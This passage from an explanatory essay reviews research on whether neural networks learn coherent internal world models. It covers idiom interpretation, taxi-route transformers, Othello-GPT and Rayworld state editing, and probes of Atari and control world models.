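The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Words such as "old" or "sick" fit the figurative reading, and "angry" or "mad" fit the literal one. For each idiom, they chose 20 likely next words for each reading. The figurative score F is the total probability of the figurative words, and the literal score L is the total probability of the literal words.

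They then disabled one component at a time by replacing its activations at the idiom's words with averages over all the idioms. The earliest layers mattered most. Disabling attention in layer 1 lowered F by 0.30 and raised L by 0.16, so it had been shifting the model toward the figurative reading. From layer 4 on, disabling components at these words made almost no difference.

Oh and colleagues copied activations from sentences with "die" or "kick the container" to trace the two readings. They found that the word "because" mainly passed on the figurative reading in the middle layers, while the direct connection from the idiom to the end of the sentence carried mostly the literal one. Removing the literal reading from this direct connection lowered L by up to 0.25, while removing the figurative reading lowered F by at most 0.10.

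When the preceding sentence was about a vending machine that had swallowed someone's coins, the early layers still retrieved the figurative meaning, but less strongly. Attention in the next few layers then shifted the model towards the literal reading. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored meaning and check it against the context.

The experiment covers why somebody would kick the bucket, but not what happens afterwards. It also uses a fixed phrase, whereas "stumbled" can describe a government, a company or a peace process, with somewhat different consequences in each case.

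### A wagon that limps

King and Gentner (2023) propose in *Verb Metaphors are Processed as Analogies* that people understand new verb metaphors by comparing two events. In "The wagon limped", the verb describes limping, and the noun brings to mind rolling, which is what wagons typically do. The reader matches the two events, finds that both are movements along the ground, and carries over the idea of impaired movement to the wagon. One participant's paraphrase was that the cart "bumped and rolled awkwardly along the street".

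The less the two events have in common, the less of its meaning the verb keeps. For "The rumor limped", a participant wrote that the gossip didn't spread easily, so only the difficulty of moving remained. On this account, someone reading that the government stumbled would compare stumbling with carrying out a policy. Both involve progress towards a goal, and a stumble interrupts it, so the reader wouldn't need to simulate the stumble step by step.

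King and Gentner expect a simpler process for familiar metaphors. "The years flew by" has a standard meaning that a reader can retrieve from memory. "Stumbled" is probably familiar enough for this too, so a reader may understand the headline about the government without making any comparison.

In one experiment, 49 students interpreted 14 new metaphors, such as "The boat burped". Before each metaphor, they saw a word for part of the object that was either relevant to the interpretation ("smokestack") or irrelevant ("anchor"). Students took about 12% longer to find an interpretation after an irrelevant word. The researchers had matched the two sets of words for how closely they were related to the metaphors' nouns and verbs, so ordinary word association is unlikely to explain the difference.

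The result supports the idea that readers use knowledge of what boats do. But it doesn't favour comparison over simulation, because someone who imagined a boat burping would also benefit from thinking about its smokestack. The word may also have given students the answer, a puff of smoke, before they compared anything.

### How to tell comparison from simulation

None of these experiments can distinguish all three explanations. Doing so would require a verb with no stored figurative meaning, so researchers would have to invent one. Suppose they give a model two sets of literal stories about people who "dax" while walking. Both sets define daxing as losing one's balance, and people who dax fall a few steps later unless something prevents it. In one set, they stay up if somebody takes their arm, while in the other, an arm doesn't help but speeding up does.

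The model then reads that the government daxed over its pension plan and that a coalition partner came to its support the next day, and it has to predict whether the plan survived. If it uses only the definition, it should give the same answer after either set of stories. If it compares or simulates the events, it should predict that support helps only if it has read the first set.

*How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) makes a similarly small change to literal stories, varying only the form of a verb. In one story, Rob either "was washing" or "washed" the dishes, Alisha started arranging flowers in a vase, and later there was a loud noise. A reader who thinks Rob was still at the sink has more reason to blame him for the noise. The same change could test whether a model expects different things when a government "was daxing" and when it "daxed".

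Researchers would have to examine the model's intermediate steps to distinguish comparison from simulation. They could train a probe on the literal stories to read how steady the walker is, then apply it to each sentence about the government. They could also change the activations halfway through to represent a steady walker and see whether the model then predicted that the plan would survive.

| | Prediction depends on the stories | Steadiness rises and falls along the way | Changing steadiness changes the plan's fate |
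|---|---|---|---|
| Stored meaning | no | no | no |
| Comparison | yes | not necessarily | no |
| Simulation | yes | yes | yes |

As a control, one could ask the model whether the prime minister's football team won that weekend. If the change in steadiness also raised the model's probability of a win, it would only have made the model's predictions more positive in general, much like the neuron that controlled whether a model's Amazon reviews were positive or negative.

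The outcome might still be mixed, because a model could use comparison to match the government to a walker and then simulate what happens to it. A probe that found nothing wouldn't rule out simulation. Interventions require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers would need an open model that handles verb metaphors well. Success with "daxed" would show only that the model can simulate an unfamiliar metaphor. It might still interpret "stumbled" by looking up a stored meaning.

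## Taxi routes and orbits, where good predictions hid an incoherent world

It is hard to check whether a model's predictions about a government after a setback are consistent with each other, because nobody can list everything that may happen. Predictions about routes on a street map are easier to check, because each turn at a junction is either possible or not. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, then tested whether the models had learned one consistent map, judging mainly by the turns the models allowed.

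### Directions without a map

Each training example contained a start, a destination, a list of compass directions and a marker for the end of the ride. The real network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data did not include a map of it. The researchers built 2.9 million examples from shortest routes, 31 million from shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and 91 million from random walks through the city. They trained separate models on each set.

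The models did very well by the usual standards. The next direction they predicted as most likely was a legal turn almost 100% of the time. For new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

### When two histories are the same state

So far, a state has meant everything about the world that matters for what can happen next. It can also be defined from the outside, without describing the world at all. Take two histories, s₁ and s₂, each a list of the moves so far. They are in the same state if, for every continuation x,

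s₁x is possible if and only if s₂x is possible

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that this works for any world with a finite number of states. The classes of histories with the same futures are exactly the states of the smallest machine that follows the world's rules.

Suppose a map has four junctions, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east along a straight two-way street. A taxi starts at junction 1 and drives around without a destination.

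| History | Where the taxi is | Possible next moves | Can it go east twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| east, east, west | junction 2 | east or west | yes |
| east, west, east | junction 2 | east or west | yes |
| east, east | junction 3 | east or west | no |

The first two histories have the same futures, so they are the same state. Junctions 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, and only a longer continuation distinguishes them. Checking one move at a time can therefore mislead. On a street with 1,000 junctions, a model that always allowed both directions would be right everywhere except at the two ends, without tracking where the taxi was. Vafa and colleagues make the same point with a version of the game Connect 4. They also prove that a model that predicts every next move correctly after every history must have the whole map, but that getting nearly all of them right guarantees very little.

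### Two measures of coherence

The researchers count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each move in it a probability above 1%. They then compare the continuations accepted after each of two histories.

The compression measure uses two histories that end in the same state. The score is 0 if the model accepts some continuation after the first history but not after the second, and 1 otherwise. On the small street, a model would score 0 if it allowed "east, east" after "east, east, west" but not after "east, west, east".

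For the distinction measure, the histories end in different states. Let B be the set of continuations that are possible after the first history but fail at their last move after the second. Let Bₘ be the corresponding set according to the model. Then

recall = share of B that the model accepts only after the first history

precision = share of Bₘ that is really possible only after the first history

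The sequence "east" ends at junction 2, and "east, east" ends at junction 3. For continuations of up to two moves, B contains only "east, east". If a model gets this right but also wrongly rejects "west, east" from junction 3, its recall is 1, but only one of the two members of Bₘ is correct, so its precision is ½. A model that always allows both directions gets a perfect compression score but a recall of 0, so neither measure is enough by itself.

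In Manhattan, the state also includes the destination. To test compression, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations of one history and checked every move in them when the same continuations followed the other history.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
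| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

### Streets that cannot exist

To draw the map implied by a model's routes, the researchers kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever they could. They added a false street only when a route made an illegal turn, and chose the one that let the route continue the longest. The map from the random-walk model still contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to valid routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

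Detours also made the models less reliable. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's turn with another legal one and let the model continue. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid rides from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The random-walk model's share was still 97% with a 50% chance of a detour and 74% with a 75% chance. The 74% fell to 51% when each detour was the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

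Training data also mattered in the board game Othello. A model trained on tournament games scored 0.00 on compression, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. The two had looked similar on earlier tests.

### A wrong map, or a lost driver?

Some of the low scores may reflect the models' training task more than what they learned about the streets. A model trained only on shortest routes can correctly give a legal turn in the wrong direction a probability below 1%, even if it has learned that the street exists. The distinction measure counts this as an error. The random-walk model is a fairer test, but its compression score was only 0.50.

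But the compression measure is also strict. If a continuation lasts 80 moves, 30 of them contain 2,400 moves. If failures are independent, a failure rate of 0.03% per move would lower the score to 0.9997²⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.49.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) tested this on the random-walk model by keeping pairs of routes to the same intersection fixed and moving only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 when the destination was at most four moves away to 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. Yet in 99.8% of cases, the activations encoded the right intersection after both routes, so the model went wrong later, during the long continuations.

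The researchers also found a good map inside the model. They averaged its activations over many visits to each intersection, then located the taxi by finding the closest average. This was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections. Probes for the eight directions predicted where a turn would lead with 89.2% accuracy at intersections they had not been trained on. When the researchers changed the activations to represent another intersection, the model usually chose a turn that suited the new position.

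According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes illegal turns mainly because it stops tracking its position correctly. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can replace it. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the researchers' test rides, but they accounted for 57.4% of the rides that left the map.

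Adding the correct position's pattern after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of its position therefore explains a good part of the model's failures, though a compression score of 0.69 leaves much unexplained. The cause also matters little to a passenger, since a driver with a bad map and a driver who can't locate the car on a good one can both take wrong turns.

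The two models trained on shortest routes did much worse. The same method reliably located the taxi at only 12.7% of intersections for one and 17.1% for the other. These figures are hard to reconcile with the original study, in which a different kind of probe found the right intersection for more than 90% of examples from the same kinds of model.

### More training and other training

Vafa and colleagues trained their models on each set of routes only once. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found this was too little and trained on the random walks six times. A standard transformer then scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of rides with a 75% chance of random detours. They also trained a model to predict its own next activations from its current ones and the next move, which is much like learning a transition function.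 This model scored 0.71 and completed 95% of the rides, and its reconstructed map had fewer false streets.

Training a model to predict several moves ahead is another option, but it can also create false streets. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A very simple model trained to predict one step ahead learned only the connections in the data. When it was also trained to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a connection from A to D, which is in neither route, because D leads to E just as C does.

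Whether a model needs a single map of the whole city depends on what people want from it. A driver who takes the same few routes every day can manage with much less. The tests sample intersections and destinations evenly, including combinations that few taxis would ever encounter. But Vafa and colleagues also wanted to know whether training on directions alone could produce a map, and a collection of good routes isn't enough for that.

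Searching for failures can reveal more than sampling. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes programs that construct legal chess games to make a model propose an illegal move. The programs succeeded against every model tested, although some training datasets and methods made the models much more reliable.

### Learning something new from a few examples

The taxi tests examine a finished model, whereas Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examine how a model learns a new task. A few examples never determine the right answer for every other case, so the model's answers to those cases depend on its own assumptions. The researchers call their method an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes in earlier sections, it doesn't read activations.

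On the four-junction street, one could give each junction a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on some histories with their labels. A model that thinks in terms of junctions should then give the same answer for any two histories that end at junction 2. If one repeats this with many random labellings, its answers for junctions 2 and 3 should agree only about half the time. The researchers measure both:

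R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

The scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For a street with five positions, each model was fine-tuned on 100 such datasets of 100 examples. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, even though its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

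The models were more likely to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves, such as junctions 2 and 3. Vafa and colleagues saw this as a sign that the models had learned only enough to predict legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the random-walk taxi model, which also had an accurate map. The grouping was useful there because confusing two intersections did no immediate harm if both allowed the same turns.

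The Othello results are a reason for some caution about these scores. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, compared with 0.70 and 0.62 for one trained on the game. After further training on a new task, judging which player had more pieces, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the other only 75.4%. Training on the game clearly helped with the new task, even though the transformer that had it scored lower on the probe.

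### Forces from orbits

For the best-known experiment, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star, which follows Newton's law:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

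Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the model received 1% of the true forces and predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the model's predictions. They got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the predictions of a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

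The researchers conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but I would be more careful about the number of laws.

All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model and differed only in which 1,000 points they contained. If the model's predictions followed no simple formula, the search could easily return a different, poorly fitting formula each time. The experiment shows that the model did not learn Newton's law from the examples, but it does not show that the model contained five other laws.

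The comparison program also had the advantage of being given the masses. A light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the positions are very weak evidence of m₂. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two known forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. That model did no better, and its formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

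### Kepler or Newton

A model can predict orbits without calculating forces. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and a network could likewise fit an ellipse to the positions so far and continue along it. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the design of the original experiment encouraged an approach other than Newton's.

One problem was how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of numbers. These lists were random at first, so neighbouring bins started out no more alike than distant ones. After training, the best linear readout of the lists accounted for only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A model can't work out distances, and therefore forces, without accurate positions.

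Liu and colleagues therefore used the coordinates directly, adding some noise in training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. With a short time step Δt, two are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the acceleration. When the model could use only two positions, linear probes recovered the force from its activations almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When it could use 100, they recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The 100-position model also predicted orbits more accurately, so representing ellipses worked better for its task.

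This is a good explanation of why a transformer might not learn forces, but the new experiment was easier because every star had the same mass. The acceleration therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the model never had to infer a mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test. Their short-memory model may compute something very like Newton's force, but they didn't show that it could use this to learn the force law from a few examples.

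## Othello and Rayworld, where researchers tried to read and change a learned state

In the orbit experiments, researchers read forces from a network's activations, but they didn't set a different force and check whether the predicted orbit changed. Others had been running this kind of test since 2022 on a network trained on the board game Othello. Their edits worked, which suggested that anyone who can read a network's state can also edit it, but more recent experiments show that this depends heavily on the world the network learned from.

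### A board learned from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white pieces on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board.

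The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The rate was still just 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible openings and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so the network wasn't only repeating memorised games.

A linear probe misread more than 20% of the squares, but a probe with one hidden layer misread only 1.7%. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a particular piece in the other colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves that were predicted and legal moves that were not. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

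*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probe had done so badly. The network records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Let m be 1 if the piece belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The piece is black when mt = 1. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can read m but not the product mt.

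Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the probes reached 99.6% accuracy. Editing also became very simple, because they could change a piece from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. The edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without it.

From about the middle of a game, however, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where it got the whole board right. When few squares were empty, it probably had another way to find moves besides using its representation of the board, although editing that representation still changed its predictions late in the game.

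Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reported that seven language models also learned the board layout. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each network on two Othello-like games with different rules. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe. In all of these games, though, a piece could change colour or disappear after a player had placed it.

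### Four versions of Othello

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) asked which features of a world make its state editable. They kept the network design, training method and tests the same and changed only the world. Their Othello experiments combined two rules for placing pieces with two rules for what happens to trapped pieces.

| | Where a player may place a piece | Do trapped pieces change colour? |
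|---|---|---|
| Standard | where it traps opposing pieces | yes, 2.2 per move on average |
| Adjacent, with flipping | next to one of the player's own pieces | yes, but only 0.27 per move |
| Adjacent, without flipping | next to one of the player's own pieces | no |
| Standard placement, without flipping | where it traps opposing pieces | no |

In the last version, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, only in a different order. The four starting pieces form a checkerboard, in which colours alternate along rows and columns and stay the same along diagonals. A player can therefore trap only one piece at a time, in a row or column, and the new piece lands two squares from another of the same colour, which continues the pattern. As a result, a piece's colour depends only on which square it occupies.

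### Two discs seen edge-on

The other world, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs drift through a flat space in straight lines at constant speed, without hitting each other or the walls. An observer looking into the space sees only a row of 128 brightness values, one for each ray cast into it. A ray returns 0.4 or 0.8, depending on which disc it hits first, or 0 if it misses both. The only clues to distance are that a disc covers fewer rays when it is farther away and that a nearer disc can hide the other.

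The simulator's state s consists of eight numbers, a two-dimensional position and velocity for each disc. Its transition function is a matrix A that moves each disc along by its velocity:

s_{t+1} = A s_t

The network receives only the rows of brightness values and learns to predict the next row. The researchers edit this world by moving one disc to a random free place and keeping its velocity unchanged. In Othello, they change the colour of one piece after 20 moves.

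Some versions of Rayworld use larger discs and as few as five rays, and in another version the discs vanish for a few frames. The trained network predicted almost as well as possible in every version of both worlds, so poor prediction can't explain why some edits failed.

### Three ways to write a state

An edit takes the network's activations z and a target state s*, such as a board with one piece changed. It produces new activations z*, from which the network makes its next prediction. Brodjian and colleagues compared three ways to compute z*.

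**The linear-probe edit** uses a linear probe, f(z) = Wz + b, and makes the smallest change to the activations that would give the desired reading:

z* = z + αW⁺(s* − f(z))

W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, converts a desired change in the probe's reading into a change in the activations. With α = 1, the new reading equals the target exactly. Tang and colleagues used much the same step to erase the removal tag in the box task, with a target reading of zero.

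**The gradient edit** uses a probe with one hidden layer, as in the original Othello experiments. It takes 100 small steps, each bringing the probe's reading closer to the target, and repeats this in every later layer.

**The inverse map** works in the opposite direction. It is a small network, g, that learns to predict the activations from the simulator's state:

z* = g(s*)

The researchers trained it on about 1.2 million pairs of states and activations, without any examples of edits. Its output replaces the activations at one layer, and the remaining layers produce the prediction.

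### Measuring whether an edit worked

A successful edit should make the network predict what the simulator would show after the same change. The Edit Index measures this on the part of the output that the edit should affect. Let d_edited be the distance between the network's new prediction and the correct result for the edited world, and d_original the distance between that prediction and the correct result for the unedited world. Then

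Edit Index = (d_original − d_edited) / (d_original + d_edited)

Suppose moving a disc should raise the brightness of one ray from 0 to 0.8, and the network predicts 0.6 after the edit. The prediction differs from the old value by 0.6 and from the new one by 0.2, so the index is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = +0.5. The index would be +1 if the network predicted 0.8, and −1 if it still predicted 0. In Othello, the index uses the predicted move probabilities for the squares where the change of colour makes a move legal or illegal.

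An edit could get this part right and ruin the rest of the output, so the researchers also calculated Edit Fidelity, the share of the error in the whole output that the edit removes. They counted an edit as successful if it had an index of at least +0.4 and a fidelity of at least 0.25.

### Readable boards that would not change

The table gives decodability and the Edit Index for some of the worlds. Decodability measures how well a linear probe performs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than ignoring the network. For each edit, the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best.

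| | Decodability | Linear-probe edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent, with flipping | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent, without flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, without flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Standard Rayworld | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld with 8 rays | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

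All three edits worked in standard Othello. In the checkerboard game, a probe decoded the board perfectly, yet every edit left the prediction almost unchanged. A probe can read that board from the occupied squares alone, and it scored 1.000 even on the raw list of moves and on a network with random weights. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wanted to exclude this problem when they required that no equally simple function work directly on the input.

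The failure of these edits is also less surprising than it seems from the −0.95. No game in the training data ever had a black piece on a square meant for a white one, so the network had no way to learn which moves would then be legal. The researchers can work out the legal moves from the rules, but a person who had only seen those games might not be able to.

The adjacent game without flipping is a better test because its legal moves still depend on colour. Each piece keeps the colour of the player who placed it, so a probe can get the colours from the order of the moves. The probe did no better on the network's activations than on the moves themselves.

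Some of the poor results, however, came from the choice of test. Without flipping, the number of pieces of each colour depends only on the moves made, so no real game can reach a board with a single piece changed. When the researchers instead changed one black and one white piece to produce a board that could occur, the inverse map scored +0.88, although both probe-based edits still failed. An inverse map trained only on boards after 20 moves could also make the single-piece changes, with an index of +0.86. This map worked after nearby even-numbered moves but failed after odd-numbered ones, when the other player is next.

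Even so, the trend across the four games supports the view that simpler rules make a board harder to edit. But four games and one type of network are a small sample. The results for the two adjacent games are also less stable than the others, as their index for the linear-probe edit varied considerably when the researchers retrained the networks.

### A correct reading and an unmoved disc

In standard Rayworld, the linear-probe edit could make the probe's output match the new position exactly, but the disc in the predicted frame barely moved. The network had activations that would move the disc, but editing along the probe's directions didn't produce them. When the researchers ran the network on a complete history of the edited world and copied its activations into the original run, the index reached +0.91.

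The inverse map came much closer, and tests at different layers suggest why. In standard Othello, the linear-probe edit and the inverse map worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed in later ones. Preventing the last two layers from attending to earlier moves hardly affected the network's predictions. The network therefore seems to work out the board from the moves by about the fifth layer, then work out the legal moves from that board.

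The Rayworld network had no such stage. When the researchers passed each layer's activations directly to the output, a rough version of the next frame appeared by the third layer and most of the detail by the fifth. The inverse map became effective at about the same depth. Brodjian and colleagues think the network shifts its recent frames along and gradually refines the resulting picture, without computing the discs' two-dimensional positions. If so, the inverse map works by writing part of the picture into the network.

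Another experiment fits this account. The researchers grouped disc positions that look the same to the observer and trained probes to identify the group instead of the exact position. With eight rays, this raised the gradient edit's score from −0.07 to +0.46. Grouping positions by an evenly spaced grid, regardless of what the observer could see, helped less (+0.35 to +0.39).

The inverse map shows that people can control the network through the simulator's variables, but not that the network itself uses them. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants to move a disc. But the eight numbers would be little help in explaining how the network predicts motion, since it doesn't appear to use them.

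### Only what prediction requires

Brodjian and colleagues explain these differences with an idea from computational mechanics, the causal state. As with the taxi routes, a state is a class of histories with the same future, but here the future is a set of probabilities and can depend on inputs from outside. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if, for every series of future inputs u,

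P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u)

A network that predicts perfectly has to distinguish these classes, but nothing more. The simulator's state always contains enough information for the best possible prediction, and may contain more. In the checkerboard game, the network can predict every legal move without recording colour separately from position, so training doesn't favour doing so. In standard Othello, because discs flip repeatedly, few ways of summarising a game are simpler than the board itself.

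The idea fits Othello better than Rayworld. It specifies what information a network must keep, but not in what form. In Rayworld, several recent frames contain much the same information as the positions and velocities of the discs, and a transformer can look back at those frames.

The researchers also tried a version with five observers around the discs. Together, the five views reveal the discs' positions very accurately, so the network needs nearly all of that information to predict the next frame. Yet the linear-probe edit scored only +0.02. Brodjian and colleagues attribute this to the fixed viewpoints, which meant the network never had to prepare for a view that was not known in advance.

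### A viewpoint the network can't know in advance

If that explanation is right, hiding the next viewpoint should make the positions easier to edit. The researchers rendered every frame from a different place and trained a network in two alternating steps. In the first step, the network processed a frame without knowing the next viewpoint. In the second, it received that viewpoint and had to predict the next frame using only the activations from the first step. Those activations had to be useful for any viewpoint, just as someone who might have to draw a room from any corner needs to know where the furniture is.

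| | Linear-probe edit | Gradient edit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 rays, fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| 8 rays, changing viewpoint, previous step only | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| 8 rays, changing viewpoint, whole history available | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| 128 rays, fixed viewpoint | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 128 rays, changing viewpoint, previous step only | +0.20 | +0.14 |

With eight rays, both probe-based edits now met the researchers' standard for success. The benefit disappeared when the network still had access to the whole history after it was given the viewpoint. The theory predicts this, because the network could then delay its computation until it had the viewpoint.

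This is good evidence that the way a network is trained affects how editable its state is. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the changing viewpoint, because the successful network also had to pass everything through a single step, and the comparison doesn't include a network with that restriction and a fixed viewpoint. With 128 rays, the edits improved but still fell short of the standard.

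### The edit is gone one frame later

These scores are for the next prediction only. A simulator also has to carry an edited state forward, and an ordinary transformer doesn't do this well. In 32 test cases in standard Rayworld, the inverse map scored +0.61 on the first frame but −0.63 on the next, so the disc had mostly returned to its old path.

This happens because the network rereads the whole history before each prediction. One new frame shows the disc in its new place, but all the earlier frames show it on its old path.

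The researchers could make an edit last by rewriting the history. They ran the discs backwards from the edited state and used the inverse map to make the network generate matching earlier frames. The disc then stayed on its new path in 15-frame rollouts, but the method requires a world that can be run backwards. A user can't easily do this with a broken cup, because many different throws could have broken it.

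### Reading the ball in Pong

Many world models predict images so that an agent can practise inside them. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two such models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes read the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly. They recovered the ball's horizontal position fairly well (R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND) but its vertical position less accurately (R² just under 0.6). The ball's position was much easier to read in Pong, with an R² of up to 0.98.

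Zhang then pushed the activations of IRIS along the probes' directions. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is much weaker evidence than an Edit Index because it measures only the size of the change. Pushing a network's activations far enough in almost any direction will probably alter its output, and the test doesn't show whether the ball appeared at the position the probe indicated.

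Being able to read the ball's position from a model doesn't guarantee that the model moves the ball correctly, either. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the world models of five Pong agents, including DIAMOND. They kept each model fixed and had an independently trained player play Pong inside it. Balls vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off paddles, and one model often failed to respond to the player's commands.

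The researchers also trained new agents entirely inside the frozen models and then tested them in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21. With DIAMOND, the original agent averaged 19.7 and the new one −9.6. With another model, STORM, the average fell from 18.7 to −21.0. The original agents had kept returning to the real game during training, which may have corrected the effects of their models' mistakes. Freezing the models at different stages only partly supported this explanation.

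One cause may be that the ball covers very few pixels, so a model can lose it and still predict most of the image correctly. Lu and colleagues gave extra weight to errors in the ball's part of the image during training. In a separate test, this raised the average score of players trained inside DIAMOND from −9.6 to −1.0. The change didn't help STORM, whose main problem was responding poorly to commands.

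### Good control with a poor simulator

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in three simple physical tasks, such as moving a cart to swing a pole upright. They studied three world models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which predict their own next activations. Let z_t be the activations a model computes from the observations up to time t, and let F be the transition function it has learned. In a faithful model,

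F(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}

This means that predicting the effect of action a_t gives the same activations as processing the real outcome. Different physical states must also produce different activations. To measure the first condition, the researchers ran each model forward without new observations and compared the predicted activations with those from the real run. A score of 100% means perfect agreement.

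Probes could usually read positions with errors of 0% to 7%, relative to probes trained on shuffled values. Velocities were harder to read, with errors of 3% to 22%, especially in models that received images. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving. On the pole task, TD-MPC2 scored 29.6% for a ten-step rollout from images, and 80.8% when the researchers added the true velocities at the start.

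TD-MPC2 could still solve the task from images because it had also learned to estimate rewards and choose actions directly. When the researchers removed those parts and planned with its transition function alone, its performance on the pole and pendulum tasks dropped sharply. They conclude that none of the models they studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. That conclusion seems too strong for models that received the true state instead of images, since LeWM scored 99.9% on 30-step rollouts in that version of the pole task and its planner also solved it.

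Another experiment shows why reading the state can't reveal a faulty rule. The researchers planned with the real simulator but added noise to its transitions. Probes still read every state perfectly, but the planner performed worse as the noise increased.

Some of the same researchers have since developed a model intended to avoid these problems. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) report in *world2vec* that the model learns without rewards and reproduces the true dynamics over long rollouts, with at most a tenth of the parameters of the three earlier models.

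### Speed in one place, direction in many

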